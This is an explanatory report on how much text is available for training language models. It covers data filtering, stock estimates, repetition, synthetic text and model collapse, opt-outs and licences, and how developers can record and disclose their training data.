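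Small changes to the rules can have large effects. Li and colleagues kept 34.2 billion documents at the rule-based step, whereas a conventional set of rules would have kept 12.7 billion. One conventional rule discards pages on which fewer than 80 per cent of the characters are letters, which removes a lot of mathematics. Li and colleagues lowered the limit to 26 per cent. The choice of text extractor matters too. In *AICC* (2025), two extractors followed by identical filters produced 372 billion and 317 billion tokens, a difference of 17 per cent.

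Filtering removes a much smaller share of the data from other sources. The Allen Institute collected 238 million PDFs, mainly from academic sites, and kept 108 million of them, or 45 per cent. Its crawler followed robots.txt, the file that sets out what crawlers may fetch from a website, and did not bypass paywalls. At one stage, the institute removed about 5 per cent of the PDFs because they contained sensitive personal information.

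Legal clearance is the least documented step, and neither pipeline lists it for web pages. *CORTEX* (2026), which describes another Common Crawl dataset, relies on the archive's terms of use, which permit use for any purpose, including commercial ones. But Common Crawl doesn't own the pages it copies, so its terms don't determine what the copyright holders allow. An estimate that leaves out this step measures how much text a developer could obtain, which may be much more than it could lawfully use.

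### What counts as high quality

Data quality has no standard measure. In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022) treat one dataset as better than another of similar size if training on it produces a better model, a working definition they call fairly vague. Applying this definition requires training models, which is expensive, so in practice developers use filters to predict which text will improve a model.

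The Allen Institute's filter is a small classifier trained to distinguish instructions, explanations and chatbot conversations from ordinary web text, so a high score mostly means that a page resembles those examples. Li and colleagues instead trained a model to imitate GPT-4o's ratings on nine measures, such as coherence and knowledge. NVIDIA's Nemotron-CC dataset comes closer to the working definition. According to *daVinci-LLM* (2026), classifiers score each document in the dataset, and models' results on test tasks determine how the scores translate into five quality tiers.

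A filter's scores may not match the performance of the resulting models. Li and colleagues rated five datasets, and FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, scored highest overall. They then trained a 3-billion-parameter model on 200 billion tokens from each dataset. The FineWeb-Edu model had the lowest average test score, 44.3 per cent, compared with 48.1 per cent for the model trained on their own dataset. Yet it came first on one of the ten tests, so even a definition of quality based on performance depends on which abilities the developer wants.

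### Why the stock changes with compute

The best filter also depends on how much compute the developer has. A developer with little compute can train a model on only a little text, and so should choose the best text. With more compute, the model would have to go through the text left by a strict filter many times, learning less with each pass, and new text of lower quality eventually becomes more useful. *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (2024) showed this with models trained on captioned images. Keeping only the best 10 per cent of 128 million images gave better results at first, but training on the unfiltered images was better once the model had processed about 450 million samples. By then, a model trained on the filtered set would have seen each image about 35 times.

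*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) reports a similar pattern for language models, even without repetition, and gives a formula for the percentage of tokens to keep:

best percentage = 4 × 10^-5 × C^0.25

where C is training compute in FLOP. This gives 4 per cent at 10^20 FLOP, 40 per cent at 10^24, and everything at about 4 × 10^25. The starting point was Nemotron-CC, whose developer had already removed much of the raw web, so "everything" here doesn't mean all of Common Crawl. The formula is also in dispute. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) describes related experiments that showed no clear trend after allowing for noise, and suggests that extrapolation explains the disagreement.

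In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) tested training with no filter at all. They took a random sample of 670 million tokens from a 240-trillion-token copy of Common Crawl, made five filtered versions of it, and trained models of different sizes on the filtered and unfiltered data. For models with at least 330 million parameters, the unfiltered sample eventually beat all five filtered versions. The smallest model, with 15 million parameters, seemed unlikely ever to benefit from dropping most of the filters. Larger models also improved when they added web pages with the words in random order.

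Mohri and colleagues project that, at about 10^30 FLOP, training on all 240 trillion tokens would work better than training only on those kept by one common filter. That is some 2,000 times the compute of the largest pre-training run they cite, and their experiments used samples of at most 10 billion tokens, 24,000 times fewer than the full dataset. The exact figure is therefore speculative, but most of the other evidence points in the same direction, so a developer's stock of useful text can grow simply because it has bought more chips.

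### The estimate of 300 trillion tokens

Villalobos and colleagues, most of them at Epoch AI, produced the best-known estimate of the world's stock. In 2022 they estimated that there were about 10 trillion tokens of high-quality text and expected developers to have used it all by 2024. Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) revised the estimate to about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90 per cent interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. They raised it mainly because carefully filtered web text had turned out to work as well as books and scientific papers, which increased the stock about fivefold, and because developers could train on the same text several times, which increased it by another factor of two to five.

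The calculation starts from the size of Google's index, which they estimate at 250 billion pages. An average page has about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes up about 4 bytes:

(250 × 10^9 pages) × (7,000 bytes) ÷ (4 bytes per token) ≈ 440 trillion tokens

Villalobos and colleagues get a median of 510 trillion from a simulation that allows for uncertainty in each input, with a 95 per cent interval from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. They then assume that between 10 and 40 per cent of web text, after removal of duplicates, is good enough to use. Finally, they multiply by three to five to allow for repeated training. Taking 20 per cent and a factor of three gives

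(510 × 10^12) × 0.20 × 3 ≈ 306 trillion tokens

This roughly reproduces the published figure. It also means the 300 trillion "effective" tokens correspond to only about 100 trillion distinct ones, so adding an allowance for repetition to the 300 trillion would count repetition twice.

The forecast compares this stock with demand for training data. When the researchers made the forecast, the largest datasets had about 10 trillion tokens, and dataset sizes had been growing about 2.4-fold a year. They combined this trend with a projection based on compute and expected developers to use the full stock between 2026 and 2032 (an 80 per cent interval), with a median of 2028. If developers trained smaller models on more data to make them cheaper to run, as many do, they would use the full stock earlier. At five times the usual ratio of tokens to parameters, they would do so in 2027.

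Villalobos and colleagues expect a training run that uses the full stock to take about 5 × 10^28 FLOP, or 500 times the American threshold. They assume 20 tokens per parameter, which makes compute 0.3 times the square of the number of tokens. At that ratio, training on 300 trillion tokens would take only 2.7 × 10^28 FLOP. Their figure is higher because it corresponds to 400 trillion tokens, roughly the stock they project for the time of full use, when the web will have grown.

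### Token counts since the forecast

Companies that release their models' parameters often publish token counts. The table draws on *Olmo 3* and six technical reports from 2026: *Solar Open Technical Report*, *JoyAI-LLM Flash*, *DeepSeek-V4*, *Nemotron 3 Ultra*, *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* and *Motif 3*.

| Model | Pre-training tokens (trillions) | Notes |
|---|---|---|
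| Olmo 3 | 5.9 | The larger version stopped at 5.5 |
| Motif 3 | 12.5 | More than 15 if counted with other tokenizers |
| Solar Open | 19.7 | Includes 4.5 of synthetic text |
| German–English model | About 20 | First phase only |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | About 20 | Calculated from 15 being 75% of the total |
| JoyAI-LLM Flash | 20.7 | |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 33 | From a corpus of more than 32 |

The highest count, 33 trillion tokens, is 11 per cent of the estimated effective stock of 300 trillion. It is about twice the 15.6 trillion that Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, but growth of 2.4-fold a year would have made it nearly six times as large. If counts grew 2.4-fold a year from 33 trillion, they would reach 300 trillion around the end of 2028, or in about 2032 at the slower pace between Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek-V4. But two models from different companies don't establish a trend, and the table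 leaves out the leading closed models. Some open developers don't disclose the figure either. Moonshot, a Chinese company, released the parameters of Kimi K3 and a technical report in July 2026 but did not publish the number of training tokens, as 华尔街见闻's *一文读懂Kimi K3 预训练* points out.

The 2024 estimate also has no obvious successor. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* page lists work from April to November 2026 that is mostly about compute and includes no new estimate of the text stock.

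#### Do developers report a shortage?

OpenMined's *No, AI hasn't run out of data* quotes Elon Musk's claim that AI has exhausted all human data for training, and a statement by Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, that the world has reached "peak data". OpenMined disputes that AI has run out of data. Neither Musk's claim nor Sutskever's is specific enough to check.

According to technical reports, the developers of the German–English model repeated their best text and left large pools of medium-quality web text unused. They had plenty of text, but not enough of the kind they wanted. The developers of Solar Open report a shortage of high-quality Korean text, and they generated synthetic text to help fill the gap.

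Chinese developers face a similar problem. Stan (2026), in *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips*, reports that Chinese makes up 1.3 per cent of the world's web content and that Beijing plans to build national datasets by 2028. At that share, the estimated 510 trillion tokens would include under 7 trillion in Chinese. If 10 to 40 per cent of those are usable, that leaves very roughly 0.7 to 2.7 trillion, less than a tenth of what DeepSeek-V4-Pro was trained on.

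#### What a token count can hide

The same text can yield different token counts, because each developer chooses its own tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens. Motif 3's tokenizer can merge several words into one token, so its count is at least a sixth lower than other tokenizers would give. Recording the size in bytes too would make it easier to compare developers. The Allen Institute does this for its web documents, which come to 36.5 trillion bytes, or about 4.5 bytes per token.

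A count can also refer to either the text available or the text used. In the first phase of training the German–English model, about 23 trillion tokens were available, including planned repeats, but training used only about 20 trillion. The first figure is an estimate based on descriptions of the datasets, while the second comes from an exact count. An account should include both figures and label them.

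### Data outside the public text stock

The 300 trillion tokens cover only public text written by people. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that social media platforms and messaging apps each hold about one quadrillion (1,000 trillion) more tokens, most of them private. Adding these would delay full use of the stock by only about a year and a half, and developers are unlikely to get most of them because training on private messages would seriously violate users' privacy and competing companies control the platforms. Private text belongs in a particular developer's inventory only if that developer has both access to it and permission to use it.

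Licensed text, such as a newspaper's paywalled archive, needs a separate entry because a crawl will miss much of it and the right to use it depends on a contract. A developer could count it in tokens but should also record which uses the licence permits.

Images and video are harder to compare with text. Our World in Data's *Data points used to train notable artificial intelligence systems* (2026) uses a different unit for each field, such as images for vision systems and time steps for games, so its counts are comparable only within a field. Villalobos and colleagues convert to tokens by treating an image, or a second of video, as about 30 tokens. The world's images then come to about 300 trillion tokens and its video to 1,350 trillion. If a model used 300 tokens for each image, the same images would come to ten times as many tokens.

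The size of a specialist dataset may be a poor measure of its value. *大模型竞争进入下半场* (姚, 2026), an article in a Chinese science newspaper, describes a growing market for datasets built with experts. In one project, a US cancer centre and the data company Snorkel AI used 3,200 expert-labelled patient records to refine the rules for labelling data for a model that identifies a type of cancer patient. Even at 10,000 tokens each, the records would total only about a millionth of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's training data. Another company, Mecka AI, pays ordinary people to record everyday movements for training humanoid robots. Hours of recording and the number of different activities would describe that dataset better than a token count.

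Tokens are an especially poor unit for reinforcement learning, because the model generates most of the text itself during training. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) puts the post-training data for Olmo 3 at 45 billion tokens, less than 1 per cent of the pre-training data. But the Allen Institute extended one reinforcement learning run by 21 days on 224 GPUs, or about 113,000 GPU-hours.

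A single task can also produce any number of attempts. Moonshot has released AgentEnv, software for training agents in simulated computer environments. According to 凤凰网科技's *Kimi K3正式开源* (2026), AgentEnv can save the state of an environment, restore it, and split it into several copies. A useful inventory would therefore count distinct tasks and environments, and record attempts separately. It should also include the current model's success rate on each task, because the model can learn little more from a task it always solves.

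### One developer's remaining data under two filters

A hypothetical developer shows how much these choices matter. It holds the 240-trillion-token copy of Common Crawl that Mohri and colleagues sampled from. It has already trained on 4 trillion distinct tokens, all of which would pass every filter below, and wants to know how much unused text remains.

In Mohri and colleagues' tests, a version of the RefinedWeb filter kept 13 per cent of the tokens. The stricter DCLM-Baseline filter, which adds a quality classifier and removes duplicates, kept 2.1 per cent.

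| Rule | Tokens that qualify (trillions) | Remaining (trillions) |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 240 | 236 |
| RefinedWeb | 31.2 | 27.2 |
| RefinedWeb, with duplicates removed | About 7.8 | About 3.8 |
| DCLM-Baseline | 5.0 | 1.0 |

About 30 trillion tokens pass the looser filter and about 5 trillion pass the stricter one. The developer subtracts the 4 trillion it has already used from both, which leaves about 26 trillion and 1 trillion, so a sixfold difference in total text becomes a 26-fold difference in unused text. If its next model needs 20 trillion tokens, the developer appears to have enough under the looser filter but only a twentieth of what it needs under the stricter one.

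Much of the difference comes from duplicates. The third row assumes that a quarter of the text remains after deduplication, as a quarter of the documents did in the Allen Institute's pipeline. The result, 7.8 trillion tokens, is close to the 8.1 trillion that the institute obtained from a similar crawl. So the developer has about 4 trillion distinct tokens left under the looser filter, and most of the other 23 trillion are copies.

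Even the estimate in the last row may be too high, because the 2.1 per cent comes from a small random sample, which contains proportionally fewer duplicates than the whole archive. The published DCLM-Baseline dataset has about 3.8 trillion tokens, fewer than this developer has already used. By that figure, the developer would have no unused text left under the stricter filter, although it would still hold more than 230 trillion tokens that it had never trained on.

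## Adjusting the data account for repetition, synthetic text and withdrawal

A developer that has used all its text can train on it again, or have a model write more. It can also lose text, or the right to use it. Researchers have measured the effects of repetition most closely.

### The value of repeated text

Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained more than 400 models with up to 9 billion parameters, some of them for as many as 1,500 epochs. From the results they fitted a formula that converts repeated text into an equivalent amount of fresh text:

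D' = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

U is the number of distinct tokens, R is the number of passes after the first, and R* is a constant of about 15 that sets how quickly repeats lose value. With 10 trillion distinct tokens and 4 epochs, R is 3:

10 + 10 × 15 × (1 − e^(−3/15)) ≈ 37 trillion

If a developer trains for four epochs on a dataset of 10 trillion tokens, training processes 40 trillion tokens, equivalent to about 37 trillion fresh ones. With 40 epochs, it processes 400 trillion tokens, equivalent to about 150 trillion fresh ones. However many epochs the developer adds, the equivalent in fresh tokens never passes 160 trillion.

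The evidence for the 4-epoch figure is good. A model with 8.7 billion parameters, trained for four passes over 44 billion tokens, had a prediction error only 0.5 per cent higher than the same model trained for one pass over 178 billion. The evidence for the 40-epoch figure is much weaker. Muennighoff and colleagues acknowledge that their formula significantly underestimates the error of models that get worse partway through training, such as some they trained for 44 epochs.

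Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured the value of repeated tokens directly. They trained models with 23 million to 361 million parameters for up to 16 epochs and compared them with models of the same size trained once on fresh text. A token in the second epoch was worth 0.87 to 1.02 of a fresh one. Repeated tokens fell to half the value of fresh ones, on average, after four or five epochs when training used up to 20 tokens per parameter, and after about ten epochs at 300 tokens per parameter. Under the 2023 formula, this would happen at about 25 epochs. Among the repeated runs that could be compared with a single epoch on the same text, about a quarter ended with a higher error than the single epoch, which the formula doesn't account for.

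For a fixed amount of text, the value of repetition also depends on model size. In a test with 1 billion distinct tokens and four epochs, a repeated token was worth 0.81 of a fresh one for a model with 59 million parameters, but only 0.59 for a model with 1 billion parameters. If those values held for 10 trillion distinct tokens, which is a very long extrapolation, four epochs would be worth 28 to 34 trillion fresh tokens instead of 37 trillion.

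The order of the text also matters. Chai and Xiong got a higher error when they repeated one part of the dataset several times before moving to the next, although the token counts were identical. More predictable text also lost value faster. An account should therefore record distinct tokens, epochs, model size and the order of repetition, and present any "effective" total as an estimate from a named formula.

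### Training with scarce text and ample compute

The value of repetition also depends on how much compute a developer can spend on the same text. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, cite estimates that web text grows by 3 per cent a year, far more slowly than the compute spent on pre-training. They fixed the dataset at 200 million tokens and looked for the best model that unlimited compute could produce.

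With standard methods, more epochs and larger models eventually made the results worse, because the models fitted the training text too closely. Kim and colleagues made two main changes. They strengthened weight decay, a setting that pulls parameters towards zero, to as much as 30 times its usual level. They also used ensembles, training several models separately and averaging their predictions. They estimate that the standard method would need 5.17 times as much text to match the best result from these changes.

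Running an ensemble takes a lot of compute, but distilling eight models into a single 300-million-parameter model kept 83 per cent of the ensemble's benefit. In a separate test on mathematical text, an ensemble trained for several epochs on 4 billion tokens beat ordinary training on 73 billion tokens. *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* (2026) also reports significant gains from ensembles when data is scarce.

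Kim and colleagues expect the gains to persist with more data, but a 10-trillion-token dataset would be 50,000 times the size of the one in their main experiment. If they are right, a developer with spare chips can use them to make up for some of the text it lacks.

The discount for repetition doesn't apply to every kind of training. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that, when fine-tuning on long worked examples of reasoning, several passes over a small set could beat one pass over a larger set with the same number of training updates. Applying the pre-training formula to those examples would get the direction of the effect wrong.

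### Synthetic text as new supply

Synthetic text adds tokens to a developer's holdings, but its value depends on how the developer makes it.

In rephrasing, a model rewrites existing documents, for example as encyclopaedia articles or as questions and answers. For *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025), Kang, Ardalani and colleagues trained over 1,000 models on different mixtures of web text and synthetic text. With larger datasets, a mixture of one-third rephrased text and two-thirds web text reached the same prediction error 5 to 10 times faster than web text alone. Rephrased text alone was no faster than web text. Textbook-style material, which a model wrote from outlines, gave notably worse results on its own.

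The best proportion of synthetic text is unsettled. Kang and colleagues found that it converged to about 30 per cent rephrased text. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026), which introduces a dataset of 486 billion rephrased tokens, reports the best results at 60 to 80 per cent synthetic text. Different prompts, source texts and measures of success may explain the gap. Both studies found that the original web text was still needed.

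The gain from synthetic text can be large when human text is very scarce. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) reports that generating extra text from a small corpus gave 400-million-parameter models 3.4 to 8.6 times the value of the original tokens, depending on how much original text was available. With 0.8 billion original tokens, the multiplier was 5.2, equivalent to about 4.2 billion tokens of fresh text.

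Token counts make rephrased text look more varied than it is. In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026), documents averaged 1,243 tokens and their rephrasings averaged 708. Ten rephrasings of one document would add about 7,000 tokens without adding a new source. An account should list these tokens separately from human text. It should also link each rephrasing to its original, so that a developer who loses the right to use a document can find the text made from it.

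A developer can also generate problems with checkable answers. For example, a model might write a programming task and many attempted solutions, and a program would keep only the solutions that pass a set of tests. The tests add information about which attempts work, which the model's output lacked. *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026) describes a related method for fine-tuning. In each round, the developer generates a large pool of questions, selects a limited number, and has a strong, verified labeller answer them. The developer then starts again from the same base model and trains it on all the verified examples so far.

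In distillation, a student model is trained on a teacher model's outputs. These outputs can convey what the teacher learned from text that the student's developer has never held, so the student's data account should identify the teacher. Otherwise, a student trained on 1 trillion tokens of model output might appear not to depend on the books and web pages used to train the teacher.

### Model collapse

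Synthetic text may also damage the models that train on it. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) describes "model collapse", in which each generation of models trains on the previous generation's output and represents the original data less accurately. Rare content disappears first. If a fact appears in one document per million, a sample of 500,000 documents has about a 60 per cent chance of missing it. If the sample misses it, neither a model trained only on that sample nor a later model trained only on the first model's output can learn the fact.

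Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, on a standard text dataset. They used the model to generate an artificial dataset of the same size, fine-tuned the next model on that, and repeated the process. Performance declined over the generations when they kept none of the original text, but only slightly when they kept a random 10 per cent of it in each generation.

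Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, tested the effect of keeping all earlier data when adding synthetic text. They trained models with 9 million to 125 million parameters from scratch on a dataset of children's stories. In each round, the latest model wrote a new dataset as large as the original. Prediction error rose with each round when the new stories replaced the old data, but stayed level or fell when they were added to it.

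The second arrangement also gave later models more data to train on, so Gerstgrasser and colleagues ran a control in which the synthetic dataset grew by the same amount but contained no original stories. Performance still declined, though more slowly, so keeping the original data helped beyond making the dataset larger. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the "original" stories, so the experiment compared keeping a starting dataset with discarding it, and didn't involve human text.

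Gerstgrasser and colleagues also explain the difference with a simple linear model. If each round's data replaces the last, the extra error grows in proportion to the number of rounds. If the data accumulates, round *i* adds an error proportional to 1/i², because the new mistakes make up a shrinking share of the dataset. The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds about 1.65, so the total error stays below a fixed limit.

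Later papers still disagree, partly about what "collapse" means. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found eight definitions in 28 earlier papers. They argue that the most alarming predictions unrealistically assume developers discard all their real data after each round, but they take the loss of rare content seriously. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) is more pessimistic and warns that even a small proportion of synthetic data can cause collapse.

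A data account needs to show whether synthetic tokens are worth as much as human ones, as well as whether the error stays within a limit. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) uses a definition closer to this, under which a model has collapsed if it does significantly worse than one trained on the same amount of natural data. A model can collapse in this sense even if its error stays within a limit. Kang and colleagues found no degradation from one round of training on rephrased text, but mixtures with textbook-style text showed some of the patterns that collapse theory predicts.

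The evidence suggests that a developer can avoid the worst outcomes by keeping its original text and adding synthetic text to it. *SynthSentry* (2026) points out that this requires knowing which text is synthetic. A developer can label the synthetic text it generates, but not the synthetic text it unknowingly collects from the web.

### How developers lose text

#### Blocked crawlers

Website owners can use robots.txt to refuse AI crawlers, and the share that do so depends heavily on which sites one counts. In *Who sets the consent signal?*, Lawenda (2026) checked 3.4 million Polish, Czech, Slovak, Hungarian and German sites in October 2026. The share opting out of AI training ranged from 0.70 per cent in Germany to 3.82 per cent in the Czech Republic.

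*Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) found that 60.0 per cent of 3,369 reputable news sites blocked at least one AI crawler in May 2025, compared with 9.1 per cent of 710 misinformation sites. The text that remains open to crawlers may therefore be less reliable on average.

Some sites hold far more text than others, so a share of sites can't be read as a share of tokens. *terms.txt* (2026) cites an audit of training datasets which found that, in the year to April 2024, the share of tokens covered by restrictions on AI crawlers rose from almost nothing to more than 5 per cent overall, and to more than a quarter for the most actively maintained domains.

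These figures also depend on a few technology companies. Lawenda attributes 78 per cent of Czech opt-outs to default settings that platforms or hosting companies chose for their customers, so one company's decision can change a country's figure. Lists of sites from Common Crawl missed about a third of Slovak opt-outs because they leave out sites that block its crawler. A developer that uses such a list to calculate its losses will underestimate them.

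Surveys of robots.txt can miss blocks that operate elsewhere in the network. Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear, in *Content Independence Day, one year on*, report that Cloudflare, the internet infrastructure company that published their article, blocks training crawlers by default on new domains. More than 20 per cent of the web uses its network. Cloudflare also announced that from 15 September 2026 its default settings for sites with advertising would block crawlers that combine search and AI training, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Cloudflare Puts Publishers in Control With Default Block on AI Web Crawlers*.

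A block stops future collection but doesn't remove copies that developers already have. According to *Apertus 1.5* (2026), the developers of Apertus, an open Swiss language model, apply opt-outs to old copies too, so if a site owner opts out this year, the developers also exclude the same pages from earlier crawls. They also had to decide what to do when they didn't know an owner's wishes. For one large dataset of images and text, accepting only domains in their robots.txt database would have discarded about 96 per cent of the data, while removing only known opt-outs discarded about 2 per cent.

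The 2023 repetition formula suggests that a developer could make up for a small loss of data with little extra compute. A developer that lost 5 per cent of its 10 trillion tokens could reach the same effective total by training for 4.24 epochs instead of 4, which would take less than 1 per cent more compute. This assumes that the lost text was typical of the rest, and repetition can't replace facts that appeared only in the lost text. Still, it fits the finding in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (2025) that developers can train capable models while respecting crawler restrictions. That study used fairly small models and leaves open whether respecting the restrictions would affect larger models more.

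#### Expired licences and dead links

Some text is available to one developer but not to others. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) found that some news outlets blocked all the popular AI crawlers except one, which they allowed because of a licensing agreement. When such a licence expires, the developer may still have the files but no right to train another model on them. Whether it may keep using a model it has already trained depends on the contract. The account should therefore include the licence's end date.

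Some datasets contain only the web addresses of images, so they shrink for new users as links stop working. A developer that downloaded the images earlier still has them, but an auditor can no longer compare its copies with the originals.

Public archives can also take a long time to remove material. One organisation asked Common Crawl in July 2024 to remove its members' content. In December, Common Crawl's lawyer replied that about half of it was gone, according to PPC Land's *Common Crawl defends archive practices amid deletion claims*. Developers who had already downloaded the archive would still have their copies. Common Crawl now alerts its users to material that owners have asked it to exclude.

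#### Agreed deletion

A legal settlement can require a developer to destroy text. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a class action by authors whose books it had downloaded from two pirate libraries. A judge gave final approval on 20 July 2026, according to The Next Web's *Judge signs off on Anthropic’s $1.5bn book piracy settlement*. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic $1.5 Billion Copyright Pact Wins Judge’s Approval* (2025) reports that the settlement covers 482,460 books and requires Anthropic to destroy the original and copied files. At an assumed 100,000 tokens per book, the books would contain about 48 billion tokens, or less than 0.2 per cent of the 33 trillion used to train DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

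The case also shows why a data account needs separate entries for data held and data used in training. The court's order in *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC* describes a central library from which Anthropic selected texts for training. According to Lieff Cabraser's *Landmark Agreement with Anthropic Submitted for Court Approval* (2025), a statement from the plaintiffs' lawyers, Anthropic certified that it did not use the files from the two pirate libraries in any commercial model. A list of the books in the central library would therefore have overstated what Anthropic used to train its commercial models. The settlement also gives Anthropic no licence for future training, so paying for past copying did not add the books to its usable stock.

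#### Model output in new web text

New crawls increasingly contain text that models wrote or edited. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) examines 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl snapshots between 2019 and 2026. It estimates that about 24 per cent of crawlable pages contained such text in August 2026, up from near zero before 2022. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and has grown by 8.1 points a year since then.

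The increase came mostly from small sites with few links from important ones. In August 2026, the share was 27.5 per cent on the least connected sites and 11.6 per cent on the most connected. A developer that loses access to major publishers and replaces their pages with pages from small sites would therefore probably collect more model output, even if its token count stayed the same.

Visokay and colleagues corrected their estimates for the errors of AI-detection software, but that correction works for large groups of pages and can't identify which pages a model wrote. Subtracting 24 per cent from a token count would be wrong, because the figure is a share of pages rather than tokens and includes human writing that a model only edited. Some of the text it covers may also be useful for training. A more accurate account would record the date of each crawl and list the newer pages as of uncertain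 origin.

### Why deleting a dataset doesn't change the model

During training, each batch of text slightly changes the model's parameters, and later batches build on those changes, so the effects of one book become mixed with those of the rest of the training data. Deleting the book's file afterward does not change the parameters.

A developer can be sure of removing the book's influence by returning to a checkpoint from before the model first trained on it and repeating the later training without it. If the book appeared near the start of pre-training, this would take almost as much compute as the original run, or nearly 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP for a model like Llama 3.1 405B. If it appeared only in the last tenth, the developer would need to repeat only that tenth and the post-training. A developer with a record of when each source entered training may therefore need much less compute to remove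 one.

Courts have disagreed about whether a trained model contains copies of its data. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *World Map Copyright Cases* (2026) summarises two European rulings. A Munich court found that OpenAI's model had memorised song lyrics, because prompts could make it reproduce them. In a case against the image-model developer Stability AI, London's High Court held that a model isn't an infringing copy unless it is proven to have stored a copy of a work. That ruling was under appeal in February 2026.

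According to the NALSAR Tech Law Forum, the European Data Protection Board stated in 2024 that authorities might order a developer to erase a whole dataset or the model itself if deleting only the unlawfully processed data was not feasible. Wilf-Townsend (2025) argues that deleting a model can be a grossly disproportionate penalty, because it applies no matter how little of the training data was illicit. A good data account would show a court how much illicit data there was and how often the model trained on it, though neither number measures the data's influence exactly.

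### Separate entries for access, use and withdrawal

The data account should be a ledger, because a single figure for "data held" can't show these changes. The ledger needs one entry when a developer obtains a text, another each time the developer trains a model on it, and another when the developer loses the right to use the text or deletes its copy. Later entries should not overwrite earlier ones. The ledger can keep a source's name, size and dates after the developer has deleted the text.

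In the invented example below, a developer licenses a newspaper archive of 50 billion tokens and trains Model A on it for two epochs. The developer then uses another model to write three rephrasings of each article, which add about 85 billion tokens. The licence covers the rephrasings on the same terms as the archive.

| Date | Event | Tokens held (billions) | Open to new training (billions) | Distinct tokens used to train Model A (billions) |
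|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2026 | Licence begins and the archive arrives | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| 1 March 2026 | Model A completes two epochs on the archive | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 1 June 2026 | Another model writes the rephrasings | 135 | 135 | 50 |
| 31 December 2026 | Licence expires | 135 | 0 | 50 |
| 30 January 2027 | Developer deletes the archive and rephrasings | 0 | 0 | 50 |

The training entry for 1 March should also record that Model A processed 100 billion tokens, since it went through the archive twice. An auditor who inspected only the developer's storage in February 2027 would find no trace of the archive, even though Model A was trained on all of it.

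## Recording and disclosing the data a model was trained on

The newspaper example needs only five ledger entries because it follows a single archive. A large developer has many datasets, and to account for them all it needs a record of each that identifies the exact files and shows how the developer used them. EU and Californian law require developers to publish information about their training data, but much less than these records would contain.

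### What a usable record contains

The record below is for an invented dataset that a developer filtered from Common Crawl and used to train two models.

| Field | Example entry | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Common Crawl, English pages | Tracing the text to its owners |
| Date | Crawled January to October 2025, downloaded 2 November 2025 | Checking which opt-outs applied and how much model output the crawl may contain |
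| Version | Ten named snapshots, with a checksum for each file | Confirming that an auditor has the same files |
| Licence | None; relies on the EU's exception for text and data mining | Deciding whether new training is lawful |
| Token count | 1.2 trillion distinct tokens (5.4 trillion bytes), tokenizer named | Adding up and comparing datasets |
| Filters | Language, quality score, near-copies; 24 trillion tokens before filtering | Recalculating the stock under a different filter |
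| Models | Model A and Model B | Finding reuse |
| Passes | Two for Model A, half of one for Model B | Calculating tokens processed |

A checksum is a short code calculated from a file's contents, and it changes if anyone alters the file. The EU's copyright exception for data mining lets developers copy protected works unless the owner has opted out.

An auditor can work out from this record that Model A's training processed 2.4 trillion tokens from the dataset and Model B's processed 0.6 trillion. The total is 3 trillion tokens, of which 1.2 trillion are distinct. Model A's training has used all of the text, but the developer could still train Model B on 0.6 trillion tokens that its training hasn't used. If the record gave only the dataset's size and the names of the two models, the auditor couldn't calculate any of this.

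### The EU's public summary

Providers must write the AI Act's public summary of training content using the form in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). The form has three parts: general information about the model and its data, a list of sources, and the provider's measures for respecting opt-outs and removing illegal content. The summary covers all stages of training, but not documents a finished model looks up while answering a question.

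Providers report the amount of data by ticking one of three bands for each type.

| Type of data | Lowest band | Middle band | Highest band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Under 1 billion tokens | 1 billion to 10 trillion | Over 10 trillion |
| Images | Under 1 million | 1 million to 1 billion | Over 1 billion |
| Audio or video | Under 10,000 hours | 10,000 to 1 million hours | Over 1 million hours |

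The bands are wide. The top of the middle band for text is 10,000 times the bottom, and the highest band has no upper limit. Maynard compared 11 models and found six in the highest text band and five in the middle one. The bands also measure the dataset before training begins, so they don't reflect repeated passes over the data. A developer with 61 billion tokens would tick the middle band whether it trained on them once or 164 times.

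The amount of detail required depends on the source. For public datasets, a provider must name only those that make up more than 3 per cent of the public data of that type used in training. If a provider used forty public text datasets of equal size, each would make up 2.5 per cent, so the provider would not have to name any of them. The Commission forbids splitting a dataset to get under the threshold.

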